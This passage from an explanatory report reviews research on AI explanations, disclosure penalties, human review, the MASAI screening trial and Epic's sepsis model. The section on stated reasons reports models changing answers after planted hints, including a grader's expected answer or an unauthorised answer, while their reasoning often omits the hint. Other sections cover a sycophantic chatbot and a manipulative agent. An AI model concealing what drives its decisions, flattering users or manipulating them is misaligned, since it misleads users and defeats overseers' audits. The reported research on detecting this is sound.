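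GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning had no significant benefit. That comparison excluded the cases where AI support mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

The ranked list seems to have done harm. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists still accepted it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five named options made the list look complete. Yet they found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format based on its radiologists' preferences could easily choose the worst one.

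Persuasion can improve decisions if the model is usually right. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so an explanation that made them agree with it more often could have raised their average accuracy. But it would also have made them worse at catching GPT-4's errors, which is the reason for having a human reviewer. Researchers have to include wrong advice in an experiment to distinguish these effects. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so its positive result might mean only that the explanations were convincing.

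### The trust penalty for admitting AI use

Explanations inform users about a system, whereas disclosure informs customers, patients or colleagues that someone has used one, which can change their opinion of that person. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the result held in all 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

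Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann traced the effect to a feeling that the person was departing from normal practice, less committed to the work and less authentic. These impressions concern the person rather than the AI's accuracy, so a more accurate model might do little to reduce the loss of trust.

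Disclosing AI use also reduces trust in doctors. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, average trustworthiness was 3.88 for doctors whose advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.66 for those who used it only for administration and 3.62 for those who used it for diagnosis. In another American experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly declined to use AI, so a clinic might gain patients by promising not to use it.

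By contrast, physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* expected openness about AI to help build trust. They may be right about their own patients, who already know them and can ask questions. The experiments used advertisements from strangers, which gave people little besides the disclosure to judge by.

### What a firm that must disclose can do

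The loss of trust that follows disclosure gives firms a reason to keep quiet about their AI use, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even further when someone else exposes it. Suppose disclosure lowers investors' trust in a firm by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30%. A firm that stays silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%, so voluntary disclosure favours firms that are good at hiding their AI use.

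A legal duty to disclose, such as the one European banks will have towards loan applicants, removes that choice for firms that obey the law. They can avoid the penalty only by not using AI, or by using it where they don't have to disclose it. Transparency would reduce adoption if, for example, a bank was completely satisfied with the system but kept human loan officers because it expected applicants to object.

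The evidence so far gives little reason to expect the penalty to fade as AI use becomes normal. The penalty was smaller among people with favourable views of technology, yet Reimann told Ober that it persisted even among frequent users of AI. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which each of 1,030 American adults saw advertisements either for doctors who used AI or for doctors who never did. The penalty was larger among people under 45, who are probably more familiar with AI. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation, but it doesn't support the idea that the penalty will disappear as younger patients replace older ones.

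Attempts to remove the penalty have also failed in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that it persisted despite several remedies suggested by earlier research, and *The authenticity penalty* reports that it was significant in 14 of 16 experiments, which had 27,491 participants in total. But readers may value a human author for reasons that don't apply to a loan decision. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that labelling advertisements as AI-made reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, but that the effect was weaker when the advertisements emphasised machine efficiency. A bank that sells speed may therefore lose less by disclosing AI use than a private wealth manager who sells personal attention.

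Universal disclosure might also help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which the trust penalty for AI-written text arises when people believe that some of what they are reading is AI-made and some is not. If every bank used AI and said so, applicants would have no human-only bank to prefer. This is speculative, since nobody has tested it on banks.

The most promising result suggests that patients' trust depends on how the professional uses the AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany, and then another 570, to imagine consulting an eye doctor. AI that only highlighted features in an image didn't reduce trust compared with no AI, but AI that suggested a diagnosis did. In the second experiment, when the doctor looked at the AI output and the images together,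 trust was 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale with the diagnostic system than with the highlighting system. When the doctor reached a judgement before seeing the output, the gap was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant.

A hospital could use this finding to introduce decision support. It is much less useful for introducing autonomous systems, because people were reassured by the work a doctor had already done. An autonomous prescribing system can't offer that, and it saves nothing if a doctor has to judge every prescription independently first.

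### Warnings that lower trust

Some disclosures are meant to lower people's trust in AI systems that deserve less of it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with a model that tended to flatter its users. A banner that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but barely reduced the influence of the model's advice. General disclaimers may be equally weak in high-stakes settings. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants' trust in advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whichever disclaimer they saw.

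More specific information worked better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics. Participants' average rating of the agent's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5, and the agent changed their beliefs less. A company that judged transparency by how much trust it produced would count this as a failure, but a user of a manipulative agent needs to trust it less. The interface may have worked better than the banners because it identified particular tactics, as the note about the odd apartment identified a particular case, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

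### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language-model agent can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a bank could file this text as the explanation for a decision. The text is useful for audit only if it reflects what drove the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint. For example, an agent might approve a loan, then refuse it when a researcher adds a note to the file saying that a senior manager expects a refusal. If the written reasoning for the refusal mentions only the applicant's income, it omits what changed the decision.

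In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

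The type of hint mattered a lot. The bank examples in the table are illustrations and were not part of Young's test.

| Planted hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Similar influence in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | A previous refusal in the applicant's file |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | A senior manager's opinion |
| An answer hidden in the question's data tags | 69.9% | A code in the application record |
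| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | The result that a compliance check will accept |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | Data the agent should not have seen |

Models were least likely to mention the influence of earlier decisions and the opinions of important people. An agent in a bank will encounter these ordinary influences far more often than a stolen answer key.

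The exact percentages are uncertain. A different method of classifying the same responses put the overall rate at 83%. Young also cites an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time, compared with 75% in the new test, which used more explicit hints. The new test also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. Still, every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that appeared to have changed its answer.

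A reviewer who reads only the final answer is likely to see much less than one who also reads the reasoning. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that stores an agent's conclusions but discards its reasoning could lose most of the evidence about what influenced the agent.

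Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test, replaced it with an ellipsis, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the hint. Given 16 attempts, one small model mentioned a professor's hint at least once nearly 90% of the time, but extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags.

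Their objection is fair, but it offers little reassurance to an auditor. A reviewer normally reads one account of a decision, not 16. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also sets a more demanding standard, under which information in the prompt must reach the answer through the written reasoning, without bypassing it. If an applicant's ethnicity affected a refusal by bypassing the written reasoning, it would hardly matter to the applicant that the reasoning was all true.

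### Records that a reviewer can check

An action log is more dependable evidence of what an agent did, provided the surrounding software writes it and the agent can't alter it. A payment log records the amount, the recipient and the time, which a clerk can compare with the bank's accounts. But the log doesn't give the reason for the payment, and an entry showing that the agent opened a contract doesn't prove that the contract affected its decision.

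The sources a model cites have a similar limitation. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) distinguishes between a source that supports a claim and a source the model actually used to produce it. The paper cites research in which up to 57% of citations were to sources the model had not used to produce the claim, apparently because the model produced the claim first and found a source afterwards.

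How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A lawyer checking whether a legal claim is correct can read the cited passage in the judgment. If the passage supports the claim, it matters little when the model found it. A borrower who wants the real reason for being refused a loan has more cause to worry, because an agent could cite an accurate bank statement that had no effect on its decision.

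To test whether their own organisation's system actually used a source, Ozturk and Aydiner altered the source and ran the system again. All five responses changed to match. Five cases are too few to establish much, particularly when the developers ran the test, but a bank could run the same test on hundreds of loan files. Ozturk and Aydiner also note that a complete, signed record can describe a wrong answer, so someone still has to check even good records.

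### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many explanations probably only persuade, as critics could argue from these results, but an explanation can be useful if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. When a summary of an 80-page contract links each statement to a clause, a reader can check a statement by reading that clause instead of the whole contract. A heatmap doesn't save a doctor this effort, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the highlighted patch shows pneumonia.

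The invoice reviewer in the earlier example approved payments without looking because a check worth $1.14 to them took $5 worth of effort. Suppose the agent displays the invoice next to the matching order and delivery note, so the same check takes $1 worth of effort. The reviewer then has a reason to look, even without extra training or a change in how much they trust the agent.

Quick checks work better for false statements than for omissions. If the contract summary leaves out a penalty clause, the lawyer has no link to follow and may never notice. Some outputs can't be checked quickly. A prediction that a borrower will default may come with excellent reasons, but nobody can verify it until the borrower has had time to repay. To evaluate predictions like this, a bank has to compare many decisions with later outcomes, and explaining each decision is a poor substitute.

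The experiments support this argument only indirectly, because none varied the effort needed for checking while keeping everything else the same. The note about the unusual apartments comes closest, because it pointed people to the unusual feature, and anyone could quickly see that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

### Volunteers and accountable professionals

The apartment experiments paid participants a flat fee of a few dollars, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The clinicians and radiologists had expertise, but no patient suffered if they were wrong. A doctor who could lose a licence might check an explanation more carefully than a volunteer would. The same doctor might also follow the system more readily, because a mistake against its advice would be harder to defend. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

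These experiments also contain far more AI errors than a usable autonomous system would make. Half the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician came from a biased model, and GPT-4 was wrong in at least a fifth of the radiology cases. Someone reviewing an agent with an error rate of 0.5% would see an average of one mistake in every 200 cases, and might review cases for months. An explanation that keeps a radiologist alert for 20 cases may not keep a reviewer alert for that long.

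Experiments on disclosure mostly measure what people say about hypothetical encounters. In the first German experiment, people trusted decisions less when AI had suggested a diagnosis, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice. Real patients may also have few other doctors to choose from, and a borrower who needs a mortgage may accept an automated decision from a bank they don't much trust.

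There seem to be no comparable experiments with working lenders and lawyers. Results from radiology may not apply to them, because professions differ in how quickly they can discover an error. A lawyer can often verify a citation within minutes, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

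## Experiments and trials on human review

Human review makes an AI system safer only if reviewers catch its mistakes without adding too many of their own. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most oversight rules assume people can do this. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

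Green thinks that bans on fully automated decisions, human discretion and requirements for meaningful oversight are all unreliable safeguards. An agency can get around a ban by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Meaningful oversight usually requires reviewers to understand the system and resist automation bias, but the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

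Green's more serious criticism is that weak oversight lets flawed systems into use. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges' discretion to address them. Green argues that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

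Green proposes that agencies be required to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The FDA similarly required IDx-DR's developer to test the whole process in clinics.

The critique covers only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, not later audits or monitoring of error rates. Green also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors may well be worth paying for, but a regulator might approve the system on the assumption that the reviewer catches nearly all of them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does little to prevent this.

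### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varies. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone.

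One of the experiments tested several tasks with the same design and the same AI accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

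When the AI was better at the task than people, the human-AI combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Organisations usually consider letting a system act alone only when it does the task better than their staff, so a reviewer with the final say seems to help most with systems that should not yet act alone.

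Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Working together went better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the agents.

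*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised clinical trials of doctors who used language models, and the doctors did not clearly outperform the model working alone in any of them.

A bank can't decide from these averages alone whether to keep its reviewers. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, people made every decision with AI advice, while a bank's reviewer mainly has to stop rare mistakes. An average also gives minor and disastrous errors the same weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary invoices but reliably stops million-dollar payments to the wrong account could be well worth keeping.

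### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice measure more directly whether they catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

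| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice. But the table compares only good and bad advice and gives no figure for radiologists who received no advice, so some of the gap could exist because the images paired with bad advice were harder.

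A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the results don't prove that experts are immune to automation bias.

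Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's, after statistical adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

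Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or about 65%. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, the result is worrying for organisations that rely on citations to make review reliable.

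Some studies in more realistic settings report better results. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI diagnosis made pathologists less accurate in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That percentage is of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors pathologists caught. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The doctors who had help therefore probably weren't copying the chatbot, but the result doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

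### Bankers who knew that the system discriminated

Reviewers can also fail when they aren't especially obedient. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier decided how much of a small loan to repay, or had done sums for five minutes. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had repaid more or done more sums.

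The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work without AI, with a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no detectable effect on reliance, since participants followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not for Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

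Yet participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. Participants ignored most of the good advice but were still influenced by some of the bias. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people followed biased AI suggestions more closely (summarised in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Reviewers have to tell good advice from bad, which they can't do by being generally sceptical or generally trusting.

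Incentives made the problem worse. Most of the Joint Research Centre's participants would have earned more by always following either system, including the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A bank that judges its overseers only on loan repayments may reward them for accepting discrimination.

### Why reviewers miss errors

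Like the experiments on explanations, these mostly contained far more AI errors than a usable autonomous system would make, so they probably make review look easier than it is. When errors are rare, reviewers may be slower to notice them because they don't expect them, as well as because their attention lapses. Similar reasoning about expectations was part of why the designers of a Swedish breast-screening trial showed radiologists the AI's risk scores. They expected people to look harder when cancer was more likely.

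In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led them to move 38 correct judgements to the wrong side of a 25% threshold, while good advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

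Reviewers who see the system's answer before forming a view may also look mainly for evidence that supports that answer. They defer more to the system when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Disagreeing with an AI system usually takes more work than agreeing with it. A credit analyst may be able to accept a refusal with one click but need a written justification and a manager's approval to overturn it. An analyst with only mild doubts then has a good reason to let the refusal stand. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also wanted more guidance on when to override, since an unexplained override is hard to defend if it turns out badly.

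Giving reviewers more time to catch errors in each case adds many hours of work. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases with a 1% error rate, and a reviewer catches half of the 100 errors. At five minutes per case, the review takes 833 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each error caught. Each extra minute per case adds about 167 hours.

The reviewer will also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 errors while removing 50, and the total rises from 100 to 149. At a 50% catch rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about one correct decision in 200.

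### One radiologist instead of two

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, provides the best evidence on whether some human review can be safely removed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

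The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until they had read the image themselves. Examinations that the AI failed to process got the standard double reading.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues built a safety check into the trial they report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. After about 80,000 women had joined, they could stop the trial if AI-supported screening was finding no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard screening.

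| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The trial therefore concentrated human attention on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the detected cancers. Across all the women in the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and produced almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

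The main test was the number of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

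The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new process if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They narrowly did so, as the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

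AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, and later screening rounds should make the balance of benefit and harm clearer.

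MASAI shows that a hospital can drop the second human reading in most cases if AI sorts the cases and helps the remaining reader. The trial removed the second reader and added AI at the same time, so it doesn't show that the second reader was useless. It also used only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

People kept control of every medical decision. At least one radiologist read each image, only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The AI decided on its own only whether a second radiologist would read the image, which matters if the first radiologist misses a cancer.

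The trial didn't test the obvious next step, which would be to let the AI clear the lowest-risk images by itself. In the safety analysis, this would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing healthcare professionals, and Lång and colleagues note that keeping a radiologist in charge also avoids unresolved legal and ethical questions. A hospital might therefore keep the last human reader even if that reader added very little accuracy.

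Women seemed willing to take part. Only 172 (0.2%) of the 106,106 who came for screening opted out, although most Americans in the Pew survey said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI. The women knew a radiologist would still be involved, and opting out took some effort, so the opt-out rate is weak evidence of how they would react to AI alone.

### Remedies for weak review

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's output should protect their independence, but physicians who did this in Chanda and colleagues' study still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI first, so it is unclear whether the order helped. A 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both did better than ordinary reference materials, so the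 evidence doesn't clearly favour either order. Judging first also means doing the whole task, which removes most of the time saving. It added less work in MASAI, because the radiologist had to read the image anyway and the software only delayed showing its marks.

Warnings about particular cases have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two cues together, so either could account for the gain. The traffic light may also work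 less well in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other models could presumably spot those more easily than natural errors, which different models tend to share, as Kim and colleagues found.

Planted errors can measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes. In the example with 10,000 cases, the agreement rate barely distinguishes good reviewers from bad ones: a perfect reviewer agrees with the system 99% of the time, one who catches half the errors agrees 99.5% of the time, and one who approves everything without checking agrees 100% of the time. If the bank adds 100 fake cases with known errors and the reviewer catches 50, it can estimate the catch rate at between 40% and 60%. At five minutes each, the fake cases add only about eight hours of work, though the bank has to make sure that none of them takes effect.

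The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require tests of whether human oversight works. It reports that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Planting errors in the AI's output might therefore reveal weak reviewers without improving them, unless they also get feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. None of these studies tested whether planted errors improve review over months of ordinary work.

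The evidence is strongest for routing uncertain cases to people, because of the MASAI trial. The table applies this approach to the 10,000 cases. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the system can flag 20% of cases containing 80% of the errors, and that a reviewer who has four times as long per case catches 80% of errors instead of 50%. The table leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

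| Review | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| All cases, 5 minutes each | 833 | 50 |
| Flagged cases, 5 minutes each | 167 | 60 |
| Flagged cases, 20 minutes each | 667 | 36 |
| Random 5% of cases, 5 minutes each | 42 | About 98 |

On these assumptions, careful review of the flagged cases takes less time and leaves fewer errors than quick review of every case. Routing depends on the system flagging most of its errors. If a language-model agent is confident when it is wrong, its worst mistakes will skip review, so a bank should test the flag on its own past cases before relying on it.

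Random sampling catches very few errors but can find the ones that routing misses, because it includes cases the system was sure about. If a bank checks 500 cases and finds five errors, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. But a reviewer who catches only half the errors would find two or three, and the bank would think its agent's error rate was half what it is. The people who check the sample therefore need more time per case than ordinary reviewers, or a second person to check the same cases independently. At 30 minutes each, the 500 cases would take 250 hours, less than a third of the time needed for a quick look at all 10,000. Like any review after the decision, sampling is enough by itself only for mistakes that the bank can reverse or afford.

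## Performance records of systems in use

Checking a random sample of decisions also shows whether a system still performs as well as it did before launch. A launch test is only a snapshot of particular people at a particular time, as *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* points out. Patients, treatments and medical practice keep changing, which can leave a model outdated and potentially misleading, according to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, for instance, its models have to make predictions about patients the original tests may not have included.

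A test can also mislead from the first day if the developer measured something other than what the deployer needs. This seems to have been the main problem with a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high.

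Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The table counts a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

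| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases. It also produced about seven false alarms for every correct alert, which may lead staff to ignore all of them. Many of the correct alerts added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

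In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by predicting what doctors already suspected. Singh thought this definition wasn't meaningful to hospitals or patients, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. A hospital that saw only the AUC couldn't have known how Epic defined sepsis, so providers have to document what they counted as a correct prediction.

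The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Some hospitals got about the accuracy Epic had promised, but in at least one the model did slightly worse than random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It used a different statistical method and a newer clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic could train it on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At alert thresholds where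 each version caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

The new version still needs local testing. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed far more cases if it had copied Emory's. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, about 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that window and the study excluded them, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to only about 42% of all cases.

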